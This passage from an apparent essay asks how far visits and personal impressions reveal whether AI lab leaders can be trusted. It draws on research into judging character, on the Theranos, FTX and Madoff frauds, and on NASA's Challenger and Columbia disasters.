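The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, which is some of the best evidence that seeing a person can help. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated judges' decisions using only the recorded facts. The good judges outperformed their imitation, so they must have been using helpful information that wasn't in the record. The others did worse than theirs, which suggests that what they picked up in court was mostly noise. In a survey, the good judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

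Both groups had similar years of experience, so judges could not have worked out which group they were in from the length of their careers, though they might have from feedback. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked ordinary people to predict reoffending. The participants matched an algorithm on one set of cases but did worse than algorithms on three others. The gap was especially large when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right. People who judge AI labs get hardly any feedback of this kind.

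### First impressions from faces and short clips

People form some impressions from a face, before anyone has said much. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) measured people's trustworthiness and showed their photographs to students. In one study, 131 students decided whether to trust the people in the photographs, with money at stake. In another, 266 students earned money for accurately predicting how trustworthy each person was. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people in the photographs had behaved.

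Slepian and Ames (2016) found that when people met face to face, their judgments of trustworthiness based on appearance were somewhat accurate. They think people with trustworthy faces learn that others expect them to be honest and then live up to it. If so, an honest face could be a weak sign of honest conduct, at least while people keep expecting honesty. The wider research on judging personality from faces has given mixed results, as Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) note in *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*.

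People do better with short clips of behaviour, which psychologists call thin slices. In 1992 Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal combined 38 results in which people predicted outcomes from less than five minutes of someone's behaviour, and found an average accuracy equivalent to a correlation of .39. In a 1993 study, strangers rated university teachers from silent clips lasting 30 seconds in total, and their ratings closely matched the evaluations the teachers' students gave at the end of the semester.

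This ability is real, but student evaluations are themselves a kind of impression, and warmth and enthusiasm are easier to see than restraint under commercial pressure. Ambady and Rosenthal also found that clips of four or five minutes gave no better predictions than clips of under half a minute. That gives some reason to doubt that the second hour of a friendly tour adds much to the first few minutes, unless the visitor sees the staff do something new.

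### Character and situation

Even an accurate judgment of someone's character does not establish what that person will do under pressure. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment with 40 students who were training to be ministers at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to walk to another building to give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. The experimenter told some students they had plenty of time, some to go straight over, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

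Some help was offered by 63 percent of the students with time to spare, 45 percent of those who were on time, and 10 percent of those who were late. Students about to speak on the Good Samaritan helped somewhat more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students' answers to questionnaires about the nature of their faith did not predict who would stop.

Anyone who had met these students over coffee would probably have thought them kind, and would have been right about many of them. Knowing which students were late would have been more useful for predicting what they did. A rival's launch or a promise to investors puts similar pressure on staff at a frontier lab, and someone who visits on an ordinary day is unlikely to see how they behave under it.

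Personality psychologists have objected to concluding too much from experiments like this one. Darley and Batson measured types of religious belief, which are poor stand-ins for kindness, so the experiment hardly shows that kindness doesn't matter. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations. The effect of hurry in the seminary study came to about .39. Critics of personality research had long dismissed traits because they predicted behaviour with correlations of no more than .30 to .40, but by the same measure hurry predicted it no better.

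Seymour Epstein had made a different reply in 1979. He showed that although people's behaviour on one occasion is a poor guide to their behaviour on another, averages over many occasions are very stable. For example, if people's conduct on one day correlates only .20 with their conduct on any other day, their average over 14 days will correlate about .78 with their average over another 14.

So character matters a great deal for how someone behaves in general. A lab's safety depends partly on general conduct, such as how carefully engineers look into odd test results week after week. But it may also depend on a single decision about whether to release a model, and by the same arithmetic, single decisions are harder to predict. The 14-day average would have a correlation of only .39 with conduct on one further day, and even endless observation could not raise it above .45. Colleagues who know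 a chief executive extremely well might therefore predict how the executive usually decides and still be unsure about a crucial release decision.

### What long acquaintances know

People who know someone well judge them better than strangers do. The largest review of the subject, by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones in 2010, combined 263 samples in which friends, relatives, colleagues or strangers rated 44,178 people in total. Ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. A 2011 analysis by In-Sue Oh, Gang Wang and Michael Mount found the same for job performance across each of the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality.

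Connelly and Ones also looked at what made the ratings accurate. Seeing someone often helped a little, but large improvements required closeness. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability, and made little difference for traits on which everyone would like to look good, such as agreeableness. Integrity is surely a trait of this second kind, so a lab leader's friend may know very well how the leader copes with stress without being much better than an acquaintance at judging how good a person the leader is.

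Several observers are better than one, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes. If each observer is equally accurate, the accuracy of their average rating follows a standard formula:

accuracy of the average = accuracy of one × √(number of observers / (1 + (number of observers − 1) × agreement))

Accuracy here is the correlation between an observer's ratings and the truth, and agreement is the correlation between one observer's ratings and another's. If five observers each have an accuracy of .25 and agree with one another at .30, their combined ratings would have an accuracy of about .38. If they agree at .90, perhaps because they all met the same charming executive at the same dinner, the combined accuracy would be only .26.

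### Investors' gut feeling about founders

Investors may be the closest comparison to people who judge AI labs, since they too judge young companies partly by their founders. In 2015 Laura Huang and Jone Pearce published a study of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. They combined formal analysis with a gut feeling about the entrepreneur, and when the two conflicted they usually followed the gut feeling. The weight they gave to their assessment of the entrepreneur predicted which companies would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

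This result favors personal judgment, which is surprising given the poor record of unstructured interviews. Angel investors meet many founders and eventually learn how each investment turned out, which gives them a chance to improve. They also know the kind of business they are judging.

But angel investors' aim is nearly the opposite of a safety assessor's. They expect to lose their whole stake in most companies and hope that one or two will make up for the losses. Someone who uses the same instinct to decide which labs are safe can't offset a catastrophe at one lab with excellent conduct at another. The qualities that make a founder extraordinarily successful, such as confidence and a refusal to slow down, might also make a lab less safe. And some experienced investors have put fortunes into frauds whose founders they had met and liked.

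### When a judgment of character is informative

Together, the studies suggest that a judgment of character deserves most weight when the observer has known the person closely for a long time and has seen them in varied situations, including some in which behaving well required a sacrifice. It deserves still more when others have independently reached the same judgment and when the observer has had the chance to learn from earlier mistakes.

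A day at a lab meets hardly any of these conditions. The visit lasts a few hours, and the staff usually do only what they do with every visitor, which is explain their work. Members of a delegation who compare notes on the way home have hardly formed their views independently, and they will not learn for years, if ever, whether they were right.

Somebody who has worked for a lab's leaders through a failed product, a funding crisis and a quarrel over safety is far better placed than a visitor to judge their character. Such people often have friendships or shares that could bias them, but a visitor would still learn more about a chief executive's character from a few of them than from the chief executive. Ideally, the visitor would find people who worked with the executive at different times, without asking the lab to suggest names, and speak to each separately. The visitor could ask each one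 about a time when caution would have cost the company money, and what the executive did. The answers would give some evidence of the executive's track record, and other people could check them.

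## Eminent people who vouched for Theranos, FTX and Madoff

Elizabeth Holmes, Sam Bankman-Fried and Bernard Madoff ran three of the best-known frauds in recent American history, and each had admirers with long, distinguished careers. Many had met the person they trusted, and some had known them for years. Court papers, testimony and official investigations record in unusual detail what these admirers had seen and what they could have checked.

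### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003, after leaving college in her second year. She said its device could run hundreds of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In July 2011 she met George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, and after about two hours he agreed to join her board. Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state, and General James Mattis joined later. KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company* says their reputations made the young company more credible. Private investors came to value it at $9 billion, according to Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018).

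Most of Theranos's directors knew Holmes from meetings and conversation, and few had any background in medicine. Mattis told *Fortune* in 2014 that Holmes's sense of ethics was among the most mature he had ever heard anyone express.

According to the *Complaint* (2018) filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, a potential investor would usually meet Holmes at Theranos's headquarters, where she talked about her fear of needles and her wish to catch diseases earlier. Often the investor then went to a room containing Theranos's machines and had a finger pricked. The investor assumed that these machines tested the blood, but Theranos often used other manufacturers' equipment. The company also sent investors a binder of documents, which typically included the *Fortune* article. Investors could therefore read a general's praise of Holmes's character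 in what looked like independent reporting.

Holmes gave executives of a pharmacy chain a tour of the clinical laboratory, where they saw rows of the company's newest device, the miniLab. She had told employees to put the machines there, although Theranos never used a miniLab to test a patient's blood.

Theranos's own analysers performed about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered. In August 2015 Holmes showed one potential investor revenues of $108 million for 2014, when the real figure was little more than $100,000.

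Investors could have discovered some of this with a phone call. The binders contained three reports bearing drug companies' logos, but Theranos employees had written two of them. At her trial, Holmes admitted adding the Pfizer and Schering-Plough logos herself. A Pfizer scientist had reviewed the technology in 2008 and found Theranos's answers evasive. Holmes also falsely told investors that the US military had used the device in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters. Mattis, who sat on Theranos's board, testified that he knew of no such use, so an investor could have learned this by asking him.

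Other evidence was missing. Investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into Theranos without audited accounts, and in February 2015 the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis pointed out in a medical journal that the company had published almost nothing in peer-reviewed journals. Google's venture capital arm looked at the company but didn't invest. It couldn't work out how the technology was supposed to perform, and when it sent an employee to a pharmacy to take the test, the staff there wanted to draw blood from a vein.

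George Shultz had a better source than the others because his grandson Tyler worked at Theranos. Tyler had met Holmes at George's house, admired her, and joined the company in 2013. He saw unreliable test results and failed quality checks, complained to Holmes, and resigned after about eight months. He told his grandfather what he had seen, but George believed Holmes. Tyler later became a source for the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers when Theranos pursued him. George eventually said he was proud of Tyler's conduct.

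George Shultz and his grandson Tyler both started with a good impression of Holmes, and Tyler changed his mind because of the data. If personal knowledge could have settled the matter, it should have favoured Tyler, whom George had known since birth. But two people George trusted were telling him opposite things, and judging which seemed more honest was a poor way to find out whether a blood test worked. As a director, he could have pressed for an outside laboratory to compare Theranos's results with standard ones.

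Holmes and Theranos settled the SEC's case in 2018 without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

### FTX

Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital invested in FTX in 2021 and published an admiring profile of him in September 2022. According to the profile, one of Sequoia's partners typed "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" in the chat during his video pitch to the firm. The profile also mentioned, as an endearing detail, that he had been playing a video game during the call.

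FTX ran out of money that November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that much of the money had gone to Alameda. Sequoia wrote off its investment of about $214 million and removed the profile. It told its own investors it had examined FTX rigorously before investing. Alfred Lin, the partner responsible, said in January 2023 that he would probably make the same decision again. He was more troubled that he had worked with Bankman-Fried for a year and a half afterwards without noticing anything wrong. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy.

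John Ray, who took over FTX to manage its bankruptcy, had earlier overseen what remained of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022), he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". As far as he knew, nobody had ever audited Alameda's financial statements, which showed that it had lent $1 billion to Bankman-Fried, who owned 90 percent of the firm. Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, according to Fortune (2022). Axios' *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) contrasts Ray's account with the tens of billions of dollars at which sophisticated investors had recently valued FTX.

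Ray had access to the company's files. An outside investor would not have seen the loan, but could have asked who sat on the board, how often it met, and what stopped Alameda from using customers' money. The ownership structure may partly explain why nobody insisted on good answers. About 600 outside investors together held a quarter of the main exchange company, and Ray knew of none with more than 2 percent. An investor with such a small share has little reason to pay for a thorough investigation, and can easily assume that a better-known investor has done one.

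Bankman-Fried's other prominent supporters came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, had known him since 2013 and encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him as a partner. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

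Some of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had formed a different opinion of him four years earlier. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes a meeting in April 2018 at which four Alameda executives asked him to resign. They had prepared a document accusing him of misreporting numbers, resisting proper accounting and failing to tell investors about poor results. One former employee told the magazine that the firm did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried refused to resign, so the four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

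According to TIME's sources, Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took these concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Two people said the response was that it was one person's word against another's. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond. Most of the sources were anonymous, and some had been on the losing side of the dispute. None of those who gave warnings said they had reported specific crimes or foreseen a fraud on this scale.

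MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for much longer than Alameda's executives had, but they had seen him handle money. Years of talking about charity with Bankman-Fried would have revealed little about how he treated other people's deposits. In research on personal acquaintance, closeness improves judgments more than frequency of contact does. The Alameda case suggests that what someone has seen a person do matters at least as much as how close they are.

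After the collapse, MacAskill wrote of his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* quotes MacAskill's statement that he had trusted Bankman-Fried. MacAskill, Beckstead and the rest of the charitable fund's team had already resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues called the outcome heartbreaking, and a reader replied asking about claims that Bankman-Fried had behaved badly years before.

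Members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have argued about whether this was a failure to judge character. Some say it was, because effective altruists are too reluctant to conclude that anyone is a bad person, even after learning what the person has done. They argue that if one leader in ten is dishonest, people should behave as though any particular leader might be. Others reply that people who defended Bankman-Fried may simply have misunderstood what he had done. Even the member who criticised the movement most forcefully thought it had no duty to investigate him beforehand, because people look into someone before giving them money, not before accepting it. On this view, FTX's investors were responsible for the checking. But MacAskill recommended Bankman-Fried to others as well as accepting donations.

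A third view is that sorting people into good and bad misses the danger, because people who want power find moral reasons for taking it. Critics reply that people differ greatly in how easily power corrupts them, so it still matters who leads. But they concede that people who resist corruption are hard to identify, partly because the drive and self-belief that help someone build an ambitious organisation often come with less attractive traits.

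Alameda's former executives judged Bankman-Fried's character correctly by looking at his conduct. To make use of that judgment, the movement's leaders needed to find out whether the accounts were as bad as the executives claimed, which didn't require a better sense of people.

### Madoff

Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and had sat on SEC advisory committees (WBUR, *Madoff Tipster Harry Markopolos Assails SEC*, 2009). Besides running a well-known brokerage, he managed money for private clients and claimed steady gains in good years and bad. This second business was a Ponzi scheme, which paid existing investors with money from new ones instead of profits. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients believed they had about $65 billion.

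Clients often came to Madoff through people they knew at country clubs and on charity boards. The writer Elie Wiesel's foundation lost about $15 million. Wiesel said in 2009 that he had barely known Madoff, but had asked people who did business with him, including some of the most respected in finance. Other investors came through feeder funds, which collected money and passed it to Madoff. Many of these investors had never met him and relied on the fund's judgment.

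Harry Markopolos worked for a competing firm when he first studied Madoff's results. He told the House Committee on Financial Services that he had suspected fraud within five minutes (*Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009). Madoff claimed to buy shares and use options, which can limit losses if prices fall. That strategy should still have had bad months when the market did, but a chart of his returns rose in an almost straight line.

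Markopolos then spent about 20 minutes with the options tables in the *Wall Street Journal*. Madoff would have needed several times as many of the relevant contracts as existed to protect the money he said he managed. Markopolos completed the case with about four hours of mathematical modelling. Over the following years he and three colleagues, only one of whom ever met Madoff, collected marketing documents and interviewed staff at the feeder funds, relying on public information throughout.

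Markopolos gave the SEC versions of his analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. Others had noticed warning signs too. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's advisory business.

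The staff caught Madoff in contradictions, asked him to explain them, and accepted his answers even when they seemed implausible. They never confirmed his trades with an independent third party. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which shares, but they got them from Madoff instead. More than a decade later, examiners drafted a letter asking another body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. In a second examination, an official asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades. The institution reported no activity in his account for the period, and the official took no further action.

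In 2006 Madoff expected SEC investigators to expose him by calling the Depository Trust Company on the Monday morning. He thought it would be "game over", the ABA Journal reports, but they didn't call. The inspector general told senators that many people hadn't believed Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme, and that junior investigators had been "too trusting", according to The Washington Times (2009).

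Firms with no legal power to demand documents did better. Kotz found that many had looked into Madoff and decided against investing, because they didn't believe his strategy could produce his returns or couldn't find anyone who had traded options with him. In 2007 the advisory firm Aksia discovered that his auditor was a tiny office with one active accountant. Peak Partners, a Geneva firm, reached the right conclusion by piecing together outside facts, according to an account published by Matthias Knab of the hedge-fund news service Opalesque.

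### How the trust spread

Much of the trust in these companies was secondhand. People believed in Holmes because Shultz did, and in Madoff because their friends had invested with him. Such endorsements often repeat an earlier one rather than add independent evidence. Mattis's opinion reached investors through a magazine and then a binder, and nobody along the way tested the technology. Kotz found that Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them about the SEC's past examinations. The investors didn't know that the examiners had left out the most important step.

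Support from eminent people can also discourage others from reporting problems. One of TIME's sources recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his critics. An early employee said that Bankman-Fried's standing in the effective altruism movement had discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work in it later. When a leader has powerful friends, an absence of complaints is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

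Many endorsers were judging outside their field. A former secretary of state might be a fine judge of a negotiator, but that would not help him assess a blood test. Relevant expertise was no guarantee either, and it mostly helped people who used it to check something. Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor of chemical engineering, had taught Holmes and joined her company. Sequoia had decades of experience with start-ups. Fairfield Greenwich, whose business was choosing investments, put $7.5 billion of clients' money with Madoff. InvestmentNews' *Whistleblower faults Madoff feeder fund* (2009) reported Markopolos's testimony that the firm had not asked the questions one would expect.

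Fear of missing out discouraged people from checking. According to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, a laboratory consultant working for the pharmacy chain Walgreens grew suspicious of Theranos in 2010, but its executives worried that a rival would get the deal if the technology turned out to be real. Lisa Peterson, who managed investments for the wealthy DeVos family, testified at Holmes's trial that they had been careful not to investigate too much, because Holmes might get upset and not invite them to invest. The family invested $100 million. Madoff played hard to get, which lured investors and gave them a false sense of security, according to TIME's report of the 2009 hearing. Markopolos noticed that each feeder fund seemed to think it had a special arrangement with Madoff, according to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*.

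A company's list of investors is subject to a selection effect. If a leader turns away people who insist on checks, and others walk away when they don't get them, the remaining investors will mostly be people who didn't insist. A newcomer who is impressed by the list will think that many careful people have examined the company, even though the careful ones may not be on it.

Admirers also found flattering explanations for secrecy and odd behaviour. Theranos said it was protecting its inventions. Wiesel recalled a myth that Madoff's methods were so special they had to be secret. When a London fund wanted a large accounting firm to verify Madoff's results, he replied that only his brother could audit them, "for reasons of secrecy". Bloomberg (2009) reports that the fund invested more than $200 million anyway. Honest companies do have secrets, and frontier labs have good reason to keep some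 details of their models from rivals and criminals. But a company can usually protect a secret by letting an outsider check it in confidence, so secrecy is a much less convincing explanation if the company refuses that too.

People who received warnings often judged the person giving them. In November 2005 Peter Lamore, an SEC examiner, read Markopolos's analysis and decided that Markopolos wanted to make money from exposing a fraud. In emails published as *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, 2005), he also wrote that Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition" and understood Madoff's business less well than the examiners did. Markopolos had asked about a reward, but his motive had no bearing on how many options existed. Similarly, TIME reports that some leaders in effective altruism distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier office politics. People can mistake a dispute over a bank balance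 or a test result for a question of character, which gives the more eminent person an advantage unrelated to the facts.

### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

These cases are famous because they ended badly. It must be far more common for a retired statesman to join the board of an honest start-up than a fraudulent one, but the honest ones get little attention. The three failures show that eminent supporters don't rule out fraud, but we can't tell from them how often such supporters are wrong.

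No one seems to have compared the rate of fraud among founders whom prominent people endorsed early on with the rate among similar founders who had no such endorsements. The nearest evidence is a 2023 estimate by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales that about 10 percent of large public companies in the United States commit securities fraud in an average year, and that only about a third of frauds come to light. The rate among private start-ups may be higher or lower, and a company can commit fraud without being a sham like Madoff's.

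Suppose 90 percent of leaders are honest, and eminent people vouch for 30 percent of the honest ones and 20 percent of the dishonest ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the chance that a leader is honest from 90 percent to about 93 percent. But dishonest leaders may try harder to recruit impressive friends. If eminent people vouch for 40 percent of them instead, the ratio falls to 0.75 and an endorsement lowers the chance to about 87 percent. These figures are invented, and it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. In both cases, most endorsers turn out to be right because most leaders are honest, so an endorser with a long list of successes may have no special ability to recognise honesty.

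Vikramaditya Khanna, Han Kim and Yao Lu reported in 2015 that fraud at public companies was more likely, and detection less likely, where the chief executive had appointed more of the other top executives and directors. Ties from shared schools or earlier jobs had no clear effect. So a distinguished director who owes the seat to the chief executive may be a weaker check than their position suggests.

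Hindsight also makes warning signs look stronger than they were. Plenty of honest start-ups have thin boards, secretive founders and untidy accounts. Suppose that 10 percent of companies raising money on Theranos's scale are fraudulent, and that 80 percent of the fraudulent companies lack audited accounts, compared with 20 percent of the honest ones. Learning that a company had no audited accounts would then raise the chance that it was fraudulent from 10 percent to about 31 percent. That would be an excellent reason to ask for an audit, but weak grounds for accusing the company of fraud.

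Markopolos's discovery about the options was much stronger evidence, because an honest manager could not have made the trades that Madoff described. Even if some misunderstanding made one honest manager in a thousand appear to have done the same, and only half of fraudulent managers were careless enough to leave such evidence, the likelihood ratio would be 500, which would raise a 10 percent suspicion to about 98 percent. The type of fraud was still uncertain. In his 2005 message, Markopolos allowed a slight chance that the returns were real but came from illegally trading ahead of customers' orders, in which case Madoff's account of his business would still have been false.

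The same caution applies to insiders' bad impressions. Tyler Shultz and Alameda's executives were right, but honest companies also have bitter former employees, whose complaints are soon forgotten. Other insiders were wrong, including the many FTX employees who kept their own savings on the exchange. Working near a dishonest leader evidently isn't enough to reveal the dishonesty if one never sees the accounts.

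Still, a detailed warning from a close colleague probably deserves more weight than a visitor's good impression. Honest and dishonest leaders both try to impress visitors, and both often succeed. It must be much rarer for an honest leader's whole management team to resign after accusing the leader of misreporting numbers. Such a warning also identifies something to check. The executives complained partly about Alameda's accounting, which an accountant with access to the books could have investigated.

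### Fraud and honest danger

A frontier lab can be unsafe without deceiving anyone, which limits how far these cases apply. Madoff knew he wasn't trading, and an outside institution had records that could prove it. Theranos knew which machines it was using. In such cases, an investigator has to find a fact that somebody is hiding. But if a lab's leaders honestly misjudge how dangerous a model is, there may be nobody who knows the truth and no record of it.

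The line between fraud and sincere error isn't always sharp. Holmes may well have believed that her device would eventually work. When the SEC announced its charges, Jina Choi, one of its regional directors, said that innovators must tell investors the truth about what a product does now, not just what they hope it will do. A lab leader who is confident of solving a safety problem next year could make the same mistake without meaning to deceive anyone.

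Lab staff resemble the endorsers more than the fraudsters. There is little reason to doubt that George Shultz, who sat on Theranos's board, believed what he said about the company. A visitor who met him would have correctly judged him sincere and experienced, but would have been wrong to conclude that the blood tests worked. A researcher who vouches for a lab's chief executive may be just as sincere, and may have seen just as little of the evidence that matters.

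## How organisations of sincere people become unsafe

An organisation can become dangerous even if nobody in it lies or means to take risks. One way this happens is organisational drift, in which an organisation gradually moves away from its safety standards or purpose without anyone deciding that it should. The best-documented example is NASA in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

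### The Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments, with rubber-like O-rings sealing the joints. On Challenger's last flight, the seals in one joint failed and hot gas escaped. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had repeatedly flown despite O-ring damage on earlier flights, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against this launch. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule.

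The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls choosing the launch as an example of misconduct, then abandoning that idea in the thirteenth month of her research. She had examined three supposed violations of NASA's rules and found that the people involved had followed them. She then reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters from NASA's own documents.

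On flight after flight, engineers found damage to an O-ring and treated it as a sign of possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, so the accepted damage became a precedent for the next decision. When worse damage appeared, they went through the same steps and accepted that too. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

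The engineers had reasons for their confidence. After finding damage on some flights, they made a fix, and several flights without damage followed. Other damage seemed to come from freak conditions. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and hot gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, so they never treated getting better temperature data as urgent.

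NASA had several safety bodies and a four-level review before each flight, but these depended on the same engineers for information. At the lowest level, people argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and most of the doubts had disappeared. Outside safety experts were more independent, but they inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious.

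Money and deadlines influenced which problems got attention. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, while damaged O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed by telephone the forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the reasoning. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that the coldest flight had leaked the most soot, but he couldn't quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that a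 flight at 75°F had leaked too.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they felt that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed their recommendation not to launch. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't. He didn't realise until several days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

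### Why Vaughan rejects the story of amoral managers

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the "amoral calculator" model, in which businesses break rules because decision-makers calculate that the gains will exceed the costs. She thinks this model fits the Challenger launch badly. In 1985 NASA had put a formal "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before six flights in a row. This looked to the commission like ignoring a ban. But at NASA a constraint meant a problem needed extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review.

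The engineers who opposed the launch had also helped to write the earlier analyses that accepted O-ring damage. Even Boisjoly had agreed before that evening that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The commission's hearings obscured this because, of the fifteen working engineers on the telephone call, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, so any who agreed with the decision apparently didn't say so.

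Vaughan's account doesn't clear everyone. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects office at one of NASA's centres, told the centre's director about Thiokol's concerns but chose not to tell the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to her interviewees, Boisjoly objected that she made them sound like puppets. People at NASA and Thiokol did make choices that evening, some better than others.

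Someone who toured NASA in 1985 would have met conscientious engineers who sincerely believed the boosters were safe and had years of paperwork to support that belief. The visitor would have judged the engineers' sincerity correctly but learned almost nothing about whether the O-rings were safe.

### What happened again with Columbia

In a 1996 book on Challenger, Vaughan warned that NASA was again under the pressures that had led to the disaster. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing.

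The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history similar to that of the O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come off and hit the shuttle, but this happened regularly, and engineers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than earlier, similar ones and eventually postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. They were also trying to meet a February 2004 launch date for a section of the International Space Station.

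While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. As with Challenger in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, reversing the usual requirement to prove that it was safe.

After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, tightened its procedures and created a new safety office. But Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains that safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and that later budget decisions in Washington undid other reforms. Different people made much the same mistake 17 years later, which is some of the best evidence that the character of particular managers was not the main problem.

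The board's agreement with Vaughan is less independent than it looks, because she largely wrote its chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The parallels in NASA's records don't depend on her theory, but another author might have given more weight to individual decisions. In the chapter, the board still insists that individuals remain accountable.

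### How cost and workload push work towards danger

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general explanation. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as taking place within three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first goes out of business, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can manage, and one that crosses the third has accidents. Managers avoid bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to bring the organisation closer to an accident. Safety campaigns push in the other direction, but the pressures of cost and workload never stop.

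People feel those pressures every day but may not find out where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Having several safeguards can make the boundary harder to see, because each department has only part of the information. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules, berths and crew working patterns. The people making these decisions were trying to save time or money in their own part of the business, and none could easily see how the decisions would combine.

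Something similar could happen at a frontier lab. A testing team might shorten its work because another team will monitor the model after release, while the monitoring team assumes the tests were thorough. A visitor could meet both teams and find them equally careful without learning that each is relying on the other.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

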